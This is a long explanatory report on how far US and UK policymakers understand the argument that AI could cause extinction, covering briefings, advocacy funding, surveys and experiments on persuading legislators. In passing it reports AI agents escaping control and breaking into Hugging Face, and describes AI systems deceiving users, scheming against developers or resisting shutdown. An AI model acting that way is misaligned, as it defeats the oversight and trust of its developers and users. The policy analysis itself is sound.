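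The private Senate briefing was on Wednesday. Sanders had invited his colleagues a week earlier, the day after Coxon's post, in a letter asking for "SERIOUS discussions". He scheduled it from four to five o'clock with three speakers, Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). Cotra had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, so at least one speaker could tell senators what AI agents had actually done. No one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*), whereas in 2023 the founders had been the main attraction.

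It is unclear how many senators came or what they said. Afterwards Tegmark told Fox that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously, and asked for an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the United States (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). Tegmark was in the room, but he has campaigned on this for years and had reason to sound encouraged. An hour divided among three speakers gives each 20 minutes, less any time for questions, which is enough to make a senator uneasy but probably not enough to explain all four steps and the objections to them.

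### Preparation or shock?

Congress was quiet on 4 September and alarmed by the 11th, after one post went viral. The post may not be the whole reason Congress reacted after years of failed advocacy. Its argument alone can't explain the change, because more senior people had made much the same argument before, to far smaller audiences.

Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the reaction to Coxon's warning. The first is that few Americans had any grievance against the AI industry when Hinton left Google, but by September 2026 most opposed new data centres near their homes, and 77% in a Reuters/Ipsos survey worried about electricity prices. The warning therefore reached people who already disliked Coxon's employer. The second is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Cascades can spread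 true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of the reaction is not evidence of whether Coxon was right. A politician who was alarmed mainly because others were may also calm down just as fast.

I would add the timing of the incidents, which both explanations leave out.

Reports of OpenAI's rogue agents had been coming out since July, and more appeared in the same week as Coxon's post. A warning that AI could escape control is easier to believe when some agents have just done so on a small scale.

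The case for preparation is that when politicians became alarmed, most of the proposals they turned to already existed. Sanders and Casar had announced their ban five days before Coxon resigned. Ted Lieu, who promoted the kill-switch bill with Moran that week, had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce another safety bill within days, so somebody had probably been drafting it for a while.

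Tegmark, who had addressed senators three years earlier, joined a panel that Sanders held with Chinese scientists on 29 April 2026. One of them, Xue, called the idea of an AI race between the US and China an "inaccurate narrative", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*. *Strange Bedfellows* (2026) describes an earlier secret meeting in New Orleans in January, where the Future of Life Institute gathered about 90 leaders from the left and right who did not know who else was coming until they arrived. The meeting led to a campaign called "Protect What's Human" and a declaration with more than 700 signatories.

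So Congress probably paid attention when it did, and in such numbers, because of the shock, while the earlier preparation influenced whom members called and what they proposed. We can't test this, because we can't see how September would have gone without the earlier briefings. A sceptic can fairly object that Congress was still silent on 4 September, after three years of preparation. But advocates can't choose when a shock comes, and the politicians who had a bill ready were the ones who had taken an interest beforehand.

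### Who pays for the advocacy

Much of the money comes from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a leading danger. The movement's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance. The foundation supported Horizon's fellowships, but its spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico that Horizon was a separate organisation and that the foundation had no say in choosing, training or placing fellows. That answers the charge that a billionaire picks senators' advisers, though a programme funded by people worried about extinction may still tend to attract fellows who share the worry.

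More than half a dozen sceptical researchers thought that it had skewed the debate. One of them said in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that policymakers were coming to take existential risk for granted because they heard about it repeatedly, often with little evidence. That researcher asked for anonymity to avoid losing funding, a sign of how much of the field depends on a few donors. The computer scientist Deborah Raji objected that a licensing regime would entrench the biggest companies, because only some companies could cope with it.

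Critics on the right suspect effective altruists of presenting their own case for AI regulation as a conservative one. In May 2026 a group called Humans First published a letter in which more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, asked the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Effective altruists had been involved in the group's origins, and the publisher Jordan Schachtel accused it of changing "the wrapper on a product" to sell regulation to conservatives. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* also reports a reply from Kremer, the group's spokesperson, who said that Moskovitz had given nothing to the Center for AI Safety for several years and that Humans First had become independent before she joined.

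Others see the warnings as a company's sales pitch. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, calls Anthropic's stock market launch the culmination of a years-long campaign to amplify fear and shape the rules in its favour. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon well, since he left two months before any of his shares would have vested and told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. A permanent ban on superintelligence would also hurt Anthropic, while a licensing scheme might not, so politicians have more reason to question a company's motives when it proposes licensing.

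Some advocates have no rich patron. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which existed to persuade Congress directly to pass strong safety laws. He appealed to the public for money because traditional donors had declined to keep funding the group, and warned that it would otherwise close within 30 days. He argued that closing would damage the group's relationships with Congress and make it harder for the next advocates to be heard.

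### The industry's access

The companies building AI have more money than the safety side and more meetings with politicians. Technology companies with major AI operations spent over $100 million on lobbying the federal government in 2025, according to the blog post *The Influence Machine*, compared with about $5.5 million in disclosed spending by the safety side's political action committees. The comparison is loose, because the lobbying also covers issues such as taxes and antitrust, and political action committees spend on elections. But the industry also has its own election fund. AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* reported the launch of the fund, which later grew to $140 million. Most of that money is unspent, so any candidate thinking of regulating AI knows that it could pay for her opponent's advertisements.

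Access to ministers is easier to measure in Britain, where the government publishes records of their meetings. From October 2024 to December 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with industry and about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, industry representatives outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry combined.

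The people who counted the meetings are allies of ControlAI. They concede that comparing ControlAI with the companies is not like for like, because ControlAI mostly approaches backbenchers and the companies mostly approach ministers. Meeting businesses is also part of a minister's job. However, the records omit special advisers, informal contacts and the companies' meetings with ordinary MPs, so the true total is higher. The ratio within the department is more informative because it compares visitors to the same ministers.

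The contrast was even clearer in Washington. On 29 September, thirteen days after the private briefing, Trump met AI executives at the White House and then appeared before the press with Johnson, Musk, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

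A president who meets AI industry leaders may hear about extinction from them, since Musk has put the risk of catastrophe as high as 20% and Dario Amodei's estimate is higher. But these leaders also come to talk about data centres, permits and China, so we can't tell from the number of meetings how much time they spent on extinction.

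## What do policymakers know, and what do they not know?

A list of meetings shows which politicians had a chance to hear the argument, but not what they learned. Few politicians would agree to be tested as Bryson Gillette tested the public in 2025, so most of the evidence about what they know is indirect. It comes from their public statements, advocates' impressions of them in meetings, and surveys of officials. Nearly all of it dates from before September 2026.

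### What members of Congress had said

In January 2026 a writer on an internet forum published a review of every member of Congress, made for a few hundred dollars. The language model Claude searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored the members on their concern about existential risk, their focus on competition with China, and how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people at most mental work.

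The writer named 21 members of Congress, roughly 4%, who took AGI seriously. Seven of them seemed to see it mainly as a race with China. Claude found nothing substantial about AI of any kind for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress.

Not all of the others had misalignment in mind. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, worried about people using AI to create pandemics. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, pointed out that experts who helped create the technology call it an existential threat, which doesn't explain the danger. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who worked with neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, came closer to the argument when he compared AI systems to living things, many of which have evolved to deceive. So probably well under 20 members had shown in public that they understood the argument.

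The writer called the scoring subjective and noisy, and checked the quotations used in the article but only spot-checked the scores. A bigger problem is that members who said nothing may still know a good deal. Few voters ranked AI highly, so members had little reason to talk about extinction, and some of the 151 may have heard the argument and kept quiet, as the hypothetical Senator Marsh did after her briefing. Members can also seem to know more than they do, because they can read out a sentence about superintelligence that an aide wrote. The review is decent evidence that few members talked about the subject, but only weak evidence of what they knew.

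### What briefers found in Britain

Politicians may admit more in private. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the British parliamentarians she met for ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI. For most of them, this meant occasionally using a chatbot such as ChatGPT for a simple task like drafting a speech. Their staff knew slightly more. Just over a third of the politicians were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

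The estimate is one briefer's impression, and a campaigner whose job is to inform lawmakers has some interest in finding them uninformed. But the choice of politicians probably makes lawmakers as a whole look better informed than they are. García Martínez started with those who had shown an interest in AI, and everyone she met had agreed to spend about 45 minutes on the subject. Those who ignored her emails may well have known less. The figure also measures familiarity with AI in general. A politician who follows AI closely, perhaps because of its uses in hospitals, may never have heard why it might cause extinction.

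An older survey avoids the selection problem but relies on politicians to judge their own understanding. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), a YouGov poll commissioned by a network of people who work on AI policy, found that only 23% of the MPs surveyed felt they understood AI's implications for citizens and society, while nearly twice as many felt optimistic about AI. According to Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do*, the sample was representative and included over 100 MPs. That makes the survey better designed than anything else on British politicians, but it is weak evidence about the current House of Commons because the 2024 general election replaced many of those MPs.

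### What national security professionals believe

Some of the officials who advise politicians have thought about loss of control in more detail. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security professionals for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and their median service was ten years.

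The median respondent gave a 33% probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, so respondents hardly agreed.

This result is easy to misstate, and the Institute for Security and Technology has done so. The median respondent gave the scenario a one-in-three chance, but a summary page for the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that 33% of respondents expected it to occur. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying at the launch that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years. A median of one in three does not show that much confidence. Such mistakes matter because busy officials are more likely to read a summary than a 90-page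 report.

Respondents thought mass death much less likely than loss of control. Forty percent saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people by 2050, and 26% saw at least a 10% chance. A majority put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1%.

These answers fit poorly with MIRI's version of the argument, in which loss of control leads to extinction almost by default. Respondents may think that people could survive alongside AI that nobody controls. Or many of them may have imagined something smaller than a superintelligence, such as a rogue program spreading through computer networks, although the summary page describes a scenario with no way to regain control. In either case, an official can take loss of control seriously but reject the argument that it would lead to extinction, or never have heard that argument.

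Like the public, officials think first of people misusing AI. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked for the top three threats from AI to national security, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries and 39% included humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems.

The sample is far from typical. The researchers invited 350 people through professional networks and referrals, and 93% of those who took part had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the project. Only about 16 respondents had ever worked in or for Congress. So the survey is evidence of what interested officials believe, but very weak evidence of what politicians believe.

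Respondents did describe their less interested colleagues, though. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others complained that senior officials lack technical expertise, and that the government therefore depends on AI companies to tell it what their products can do. This affects the argument's third step, because officials who can't test a model themselves have to take the developer's word that it is safe.

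But some thought their leaders overestimated current AI and underestimated how hard it is to build into military equipment. One accused AI companies of saying that everything is possible when their models "fail drastically" in national security work. These answers suggest that learning more about AI would not always make officials more frightened of it, though advocates sometimes write as if knowledge could only push people towards their own view.

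### State, local and European politicians

Surveys of other politicians mostly concern risks other than extinction. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) surveyed American state legislators by email in December 2021 and got 129 responses from the 7,355 contacted, or about 2%. Given two statements to choose between, 73% of respondents preferred the one calling AI's social and ethical risks a major concern to the one calling them not too difficult to address, and 65% thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait.

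The survey predates ChatGPT. State legislatures were then passing AI bills on bail decisions, hiring, insurance prices and facial recognition, so respondents were probably thinking of bias and privacy. The few who answered an email about AI policy may also have cared more about AI than those who didn't. Still, legislators worried about AI and wanted to regulate it before most of them could have heard much about extinction. A politician's support for AI regulation is therefore poor evidence that she has heard the argument that AI could cause extinction.

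Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous March 2026 poll answered by 40 members of the Ohio legislature. Most of them used AI in their work and believed it made them more efficient, but using it evidently hadn't cleared up confusion about how to regulate it and who should do so.

Evidence on local officials is thinner. Jacobson and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found support in both parties for using AI to plan for natural disasters, but this doesn't concern extinction risk. In a July article on London politicians and AI, Fortune (2026) quoted a speaker named Berger, who warned that the leading developers are rushing to build superintelligence even though they admit it might end humanity. Like the 2023 statement, this warning supports the claim by pointing to who believes it. One quotation isn't enough to establish how common such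 warnings are among local politicians.

Surveys of the European Parliament on extinction risk are hard to find. *Navigating the AI frontier* (Chiappetta, 2023) examines transcripts of hearings before the Parliament's special committee on AI, but its subject is members' views on bias and discrimination. *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, published by the campaign group PauseAI, recounts a session in Brussels where the computer scientist Stuart Russell told members that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control". Some European lawmakers have therefore heard the warning from an eminent scientist, but how many, and what they made of it, is unknown.

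### Different kinds of not knowing

The easiest gap in policymakers' knowledge to fill should be never having heard the claim that AI could cause human extinction. In December 2025 ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said that "most lawmakers still have not heard about superintelligence and its dangers", according to California Insider. Miotti had a campaign to promote, but the review of Congress a month later was consistent with his statement.

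Some politicians lacked even basic background knowledge. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, quotes an American advocate who met several congressional offices in 2024 and 2025. People in at least five of them were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. One representative did not know that people can't simply look inside a language model and see how it works. The director of a district office wanted help explaining what a data centre is.

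Other politicians have heard the claim and think it is science fiction. Films can make people take it more or less seriously. If Anyone Builds It's *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* collects statements by American politicians, including one who refused to vote for "the development of skynet", the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the Terminator films. This politician used the film as a warning, but somebody who knows only the film has seen the outcome without learning the reasons to expect it, and will find it easy to dismiss.

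Dismissing the idea as fiction is different from doubting the people who put it forward. Some parliamentarians told García Martínez that technology executives exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investment. She considers this a fair concern, but replies that scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton give the same warning, as do employees who gave up valuable shares to speak out. It would be unfair to count a politician who raises this objection as ignorant, because she has thought about the evidence. A briefer can usually tell doubt from dismissal by asking for a reason. People who reply only that "it won't happen" may be relying on a belief they have never examined.

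One parliamentarian did express such a belief: if a company were developing a system with unacceptable risks, its board would stop it, because "that is what boards are for!" This was not foolish, since boards do stop some bad projects. García Martínez would reply by asking whether boards always work perfectly. A better answer is that a board can only stop what it knows to be dangerous, and nobody can yet verify which goals a trained system has. Even a board that suspected the worst would know that the company's rivals might carry on.

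García Martínez also met people who assumed that a machine must be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. It only has to work out that doing what they want is not the best way to reach its own goal. The agent in the racing game, for example, had no malice toward its developers.

A related misunderstanding is about where bad behaviour comes from. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to. This may be the most important misconception to correct, because anyone who thinks that engineers write the behaviour will conclude that engineers can delete it. Such a person will then see misalignment as a company's sloppy work rather than an unsolved scientific problem, and will think that fining the company is enough.

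Finally, some people judge AI by a bad chatbot. One staff member told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" This person had tried the technology and drew a reasonable conclusion from what it produced, but a free chatbot's answers don't show the limit of what companies can build. Evidence of what AI agents can do on their own should correct this mistake faster than an argument would. But it won't correct the belief about boards, and it could make the one about consciousness worse, because an agent that acts cunningly looks more like a person.

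Politicians can also understand the danger without knowing what to do about it. One stopped García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask what a single lawmaker could do, and said, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." Since then she has tried to bring up practical steps earlier.

### Too few staff and too little time

Politicians' staff might fill these gaps, but they are mostly busy with other work. A British MP typically has three to five staff, and many of them spend most of their time on constituents' problems, according to García Martínez. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some members of the Lords have none. Staff often told her they would like to learn more about AI but lacked the time. They can't spare a week to read about misalignment, so they learn from whoever visits. Several of the politicians and staff she met said that technology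 firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits.

Congress has fewer experts than it once had. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, Noveck told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that committee staffs, where members would expect to find technical experts, were about 40% smaller than in 1980. Over a slightly longer period, in-house expertise at Congress's research service, auditor and budget office had shrunk by 45%.

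Congress's workload has not shrunk. Americans send it more than 81 million messages a year, or over 400 a day for each member. A 2024 Supreme Court decision also reduced the deference courts give to federal agencies, and Noveck argues that this moved responsibility for complex regulation from the agencies' specialists to congressional offices. Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, was recommending AI tools to help Congress handle public comments, so she had reason to stress how overloaded it is. But the staff figures show a decline over more than four decades, and they do not depend on whether her remedy is a good one.

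Staff shortages explain why an office knows little about most technical subjects, but not why it neglects some more than others. Between 4 and 11 September 2026, dozens of members of Congress found time for AI without gaining any staff, because so many people were talking about it. More staff would probably help politicians understand the argument once they wanted to, but might do little to interest them in it. Some don't plan to learn it in their own offices, like the senior House Democrat who preferred to leave the subject to a special committee.

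### What September 2026 changed

Miotti's claim that most lawmakers have not heard of the danger is out of date, at least for Congress, because of the alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation. A member who followed the news that week would have seen the word "extinction". The January count of who had spoken about AI is also out of date. After an election in which data centres mattered to over half of voters, district offices presumably know what a data centre is.

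*Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) builds on the January review and is the best replacement for it. Amram counts 42 senators and 120 representatives in the next Congress who have made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously, about 30% of all members. Claude assigned the initial grades. Amram then checked nearly every senator's grade, but was less thorough with the House.

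The counts of 20 and 162 concerned members aren't directly comparable. The January review counted members who took AGI seriously, while Amram counts those who take catastrophic risk seriously, and the membership of Congress has changed. Some of the 162 had also spoken before September. Still, the gap is probably too large for different methods to explain all of it.

Amram's top grade doesn't require a member to explain anything. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, gets a strong A, and Amram quotes as an example his statement that "Frontier AI models pose risks for all of humanity today." Van Hollen may understand the argument very well, but we can't tell from this sentence, because a senator could say it after reading one post on X.

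The national security survey may also be out of date. It closed just before news broke that OpenAI's agents had got into Hugging Face, and Tkeshelashvili warned readers to keep this in mind. In the survey, 39% of respondents were confident that reliable warning signs would precede AGI, and 39% were sceptical. Some of the sceptics may now think they have seen such a sign, while others may feel reassured that the break-in did limited damage. Only a new survey could show how the median response has changed.

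British politicians had been hearing more about the risk for months before September. In January 2026, members of the House of Lords raised the threat from superintelligence in two debates, one of them specifically about an international moratorium. The 80–85% estimate, from May 2025, was probably already too pessimistic by then, though a Lords debate reaches only the people who attend or read it.

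Some policymakers remained unconvinced through September. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reported in the week of Coxon's resignation that Pentagon officials had dismissed the apocalyptic warnings as another round of panic over data centres, and President Trump called the idea a hoax a few days later. The misconceptions have probably persisted too, because the news was mostly about who was frightened. A politician could follow all of it and still believe that a machine has to be conscious to deceive anyone, or that an engineer must have programmed it to deceive.

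This would not be hard to find out. The pollsters in Ohio who asked legislators six questions about AI in March could add a seventh: "If an AI system deceived its developers, how would it have come to do so?"

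## Does hearing the argument change a politician's mind?

Some politicians seem to change their minds after a briefing, but nobody has tested this properly for AI risk. The direct evidence is a campaign group's count of signatures and a survey of one lecture audience. Better experiments have tested how officials respond to information, but on other subjects, such as tax letters and veterans' benefits.

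### Inside a ControlAI briefing

A ControlAI briefing starts with an email to a politician who has probably never heard of the group. García Martínez found that seeking out parliamentarians with a known interest in AI was slow, and that writing to strangers worked better than she expected. She keeps writing until she gets an answer, because a busy politician may have missed her earlier emails. Nobody has been angry with her for this, and some have thanked her. Before the meeting, she looks up what the politician has said in Parliament.

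The meeting lasts about 45 minutes, and two advisers usually lead it. García Martínez opens by quoting the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and handing over the list of signatories. If she simply claimed that AI could cause extinction, the politician would ask how, and she thinks a campaigner lacks the authority to answer convincingly. She explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out the heads of the AI companies. The politician sometimes spots another familiar name, such as Bill Gates. If the list surprises the politician, she says it surprised her too and made her ask what was worrying these people.

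She answers by explaining how companies make AI. Engineers write ordinary software line by line and broadly understand how it works. AI developers instead feed large amounts of data to a neural network, which learns from the patterns, and looking inside the network afterwards reveals little about how it works. García Martínez sums this up as "AI is grown, not built." She also explains that, besides tools, companies are building agents that can act with little human instruction. She brings up research on whether AI models can scheme against their developers only after explaining all this.

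She then compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to show they are safe before the public uses them. A politician who rejects the comparison has to argue either that those rules are too strict or that AI is a different kind of thing.

For a 45-minute meeting, this pitch explains fairly well that training may produce unintended goals and that nobody can check for them, which are the second and third steps of the argument for existential risk. Her published advice has much less on why a system that escaped control would kill everyone, so the pitch has to rely on famous names for that part. A politician could therefore leave the meeting understanding why AI is hard to control but believing in the extinction risk only because Hinton does.

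García Martínez also brings polls and newspaper articles, since politicians want to know whether voters care. They often ask to keep the articles. The polls could win a politician's support without persuading them that the danger is real. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals, and gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished. ControlAI's polls are national, though, and probably have less effect than results from a politician's own district.

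Finally, García Martínez asks the politician to support the campaign publicly and to suggest a colleague who might be interested. She tries to leave him with phrases he can repeat, because he may have to explain to constituents why he signed.

The statement he signs is milder than most descriptions of it. It opens by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI for helping science and public services, but says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It then calls for Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. Because the sentence about extinction accurately reports what other people have said, a politician who disagreed with them about the risk could still honestly sign if he accepted the claim about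 security.

### What the signatures show

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed over 70 parliamentarians, and 1 in 3 had signed. By 5 May 2026, the signing rate was about 48.5% over more than 160 meetings, according to lgonza. The group had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures.

If 70 meetings produced about 23 signatures, and 160 produced about 78, the 90 or so meetings in the second year produced about 55. About 60% of those meetings therefore led to a signature, nearly double the earlier rate. The briefers had probably improved with practice, and signing is easier when a hundred colleagues have already done it. Some of the later signatures may also have come from people García Martínez briefed early on who took months to decide. The two rates may not be quite comparable, because lgonza's excludes anyone who supported the cause before the meeting.

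The 48.5% signing rate doesn't explain the total of 125 signatures. lgonza describes the signatories as having come from the 160-odd meetings, but that would require a rate of 78%. At 48.5%, the meetings account for about 78 signatures, which leaves 47. The rate excludes politicians who signed by email, or in person before the meeting started, and lgonza credits emails from constituents with 5 to 10 signatures, but gives no breakdown of the other 40 or so. The gap is probably larger, because the rate also excludes existing supporters and at least one meeting was a briefing for the prime minister's office. If only 140 meetings count, they account for 68 signatures, and 57 came some other way.

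ControlAI's numbers are consistent if several dozen politicians signed without a briefing, so none of this suggests that it made them up. But that would also weaken the case for briefings, since some of the 78 might have signed even without one. Nobody can tell how many, because ControlAI has no comparison group of similar politicians whom it asked to sign but did not brief.

The politicians who accept a meeting are also unusual. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, says the group began by contacting every lawmaker in Britain. By lgonza's figures there are about 1,400, including those in the devolved legislatures, so only about one in nine has had a briefing. These are presumably the lawmakers most interested in AI or most patient with campaigners, and the rest might sign at a much lower rate.

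Politeness also makes it hard to tell whether a politician has been persuaded. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians won't tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time, so she ignores compliments and looks for actions, above all a signature. This is sensible, but politicians may also sign out of politeness. A politician who has spent 45 minutes with two pleasant people, and who sees colleagues from his own party on the list, may find it easier to sign than to explain why he won't. Unlike the hypothetical Senator Marsh, who believed the argument but didn't sign, some politicians presumably sign without believing it.

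Still, the briefings have probably had some effect. At the outset, people told García Martínez that lawmakers would never support such strong wording, and ControlAI started with no signatures. Andrea reports that the group often meets lawmakers who had never heard of the danger but support the campaign by the end of the meeting. These lawmakers have at least learned about the danger, though it is hard to say how firmly they believe in it.

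ControlAI could cheaply test whether its briefings change politicians' minds. It could randomly choose half of the next 160 politicians who accept a meeting, brief them immediately, and brief the rest three months later. Before the second round of briefings, it could email all 160 the statement to sign and a few questions. If 50% of the briefed politicians signed and 30% of those still waiting did, the difference would probably be too large to be due to chance. Their answers would also show whether the briefed politicians could still explain the argument.

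### One evening at Harvard

Belief is easier to measure with an anonymous survey than with signatures. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the talk.

The event took about an hour, slightly longer than a typical briefing. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin raised objections he had collected beforehand. One was that language models learn from human writing, and might therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI.

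About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. The mean estimate, taking the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one the second time and 6 chose a lower one.

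The people who knew least about the subject moved most.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing. The groups are small and the ranges are wide, so a few people can make a large difference. Nine of the 15 newcomers each moving up one 20-point range would be enough to produce a rise of 12 points, and two experts each moving down one range would produce the fall of 4. Kestin and Soares call the evidence on experts weak for this reason.

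Both authors were on the stage, and Soares wants people to believe what he said there, so the results should be read with care. But the survey was anonymous, and they published a result about experts that is unfavourable to Soares. The design is a bigger problem, because there was no comparison group and people answered minutes after hearing the case, when some may have felt they ought to agree. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and the talk may have annoyed some of them. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later.

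The audience was also far more worried than most people before Soares spoke. Its median estimate was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, although the researchers were not told to assume unimpeded development. Within the audience, a person's starting estimate did not predict whether it would change. But few people who think the idea is silly would attend an event about a book with that title, so the study provides little evidence about how they would respond.

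The result for newcomers is encouraging for advocates, since most politicians are newcomers too. But newcomers are also least able to spot a weak argument. Their confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale after one hour. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better placed to weigh Kestin's objections. If so, an hour with a persuasive optimist might move newcomers just as far in the other direction, and politicians meet plenty of optimists from the AI industry.

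The size of the change may also depend on whether someone makes the argument in person. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an earlier test of written arguments, people moved up only slightly more than down, even though they saw no counterarguments.

### Experiments on real officials

Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign officials to receive information. The most encouraging one for advocates was run in Brazil and reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021). The researchers worked with a national association of municipalities that expected 1,818 mayors at its convention. They invited a random 881 of them to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters make taxpayers more likely to pay. Of those invited, 37.9% came.

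Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers surveyed municipal officials to find out which municipalities were using the letters. In the comparison group, 32% were. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. Inviting a mayor raised it by only about 4 points, because most invited mayors did not attend. So a single meeting as long as a ControlAI briefing changed what some governments did more than a year later.

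But reminder letters are an easy case, because they cost little, no industry spends millions opposing them, and randomized trials had shown that they work. Human extinction can't be tested in a trial, so a politician hearing about superintelligence has to judge a contested forecast rather than accept a measured result, as the mayors did. In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues showed 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, the results of studies on early childhood programmes. On average the officials moved their beliefs towards the findings, but about a quarter did not move at all, even though the evidence was good and they had nothing to lose.

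American legislators respond to briefings too. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) describes an experiment in which 76 members of a Southern state legislature received one-on-one briefings on a random selection of 16 bills about veterans. They were 60% more likely to support a bill if they had been briefed on it. Support mostly meant co-sponsoring, which was rare, so the increase was only about 5 percentage points. Legislators who learned from a briefing that one bill had drafting mistakes became less likely to support it, which suggests that they were listening to the content and not merely being polite to the briefer.

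The briefings mainly persuaded legislators whose politics already inclined them towards a bill. They had little effect on the rest, so the two groups' views moved further apart. But legislators who only shared an office with a briefed colleague also changed, by nearly 80% as much as the colleague did. If AI briefings work the same way, counting only the politicians who attend would miss part of the effect, and García Martínez is right to ask for introductions.

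Zelizer's briefer worked for a caucus inside the legislature, and this seems to matter a great deal. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) repeated the experiment the next year with a second briefer, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues and knew many of the legislators. He presented the same information, face to face, to 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. His briefings had no detectable effect on whether they co-sponsored the bills, while the caucus staffer's briefings raised support by an estimated 4 points.

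This is the closest thing to a randomized test of what ControlAI does, and its result is discouraging for outside campaigners. Three further experiments by Camp and colleagues, in which professional lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators in a Northern state, found no effect either. Lobbying the same legislators two years in a row did not help. Camp and colleagues mention one earlier experiment where lobbying worked, but only when the lobbyist took a legislator's aide out to dinner.

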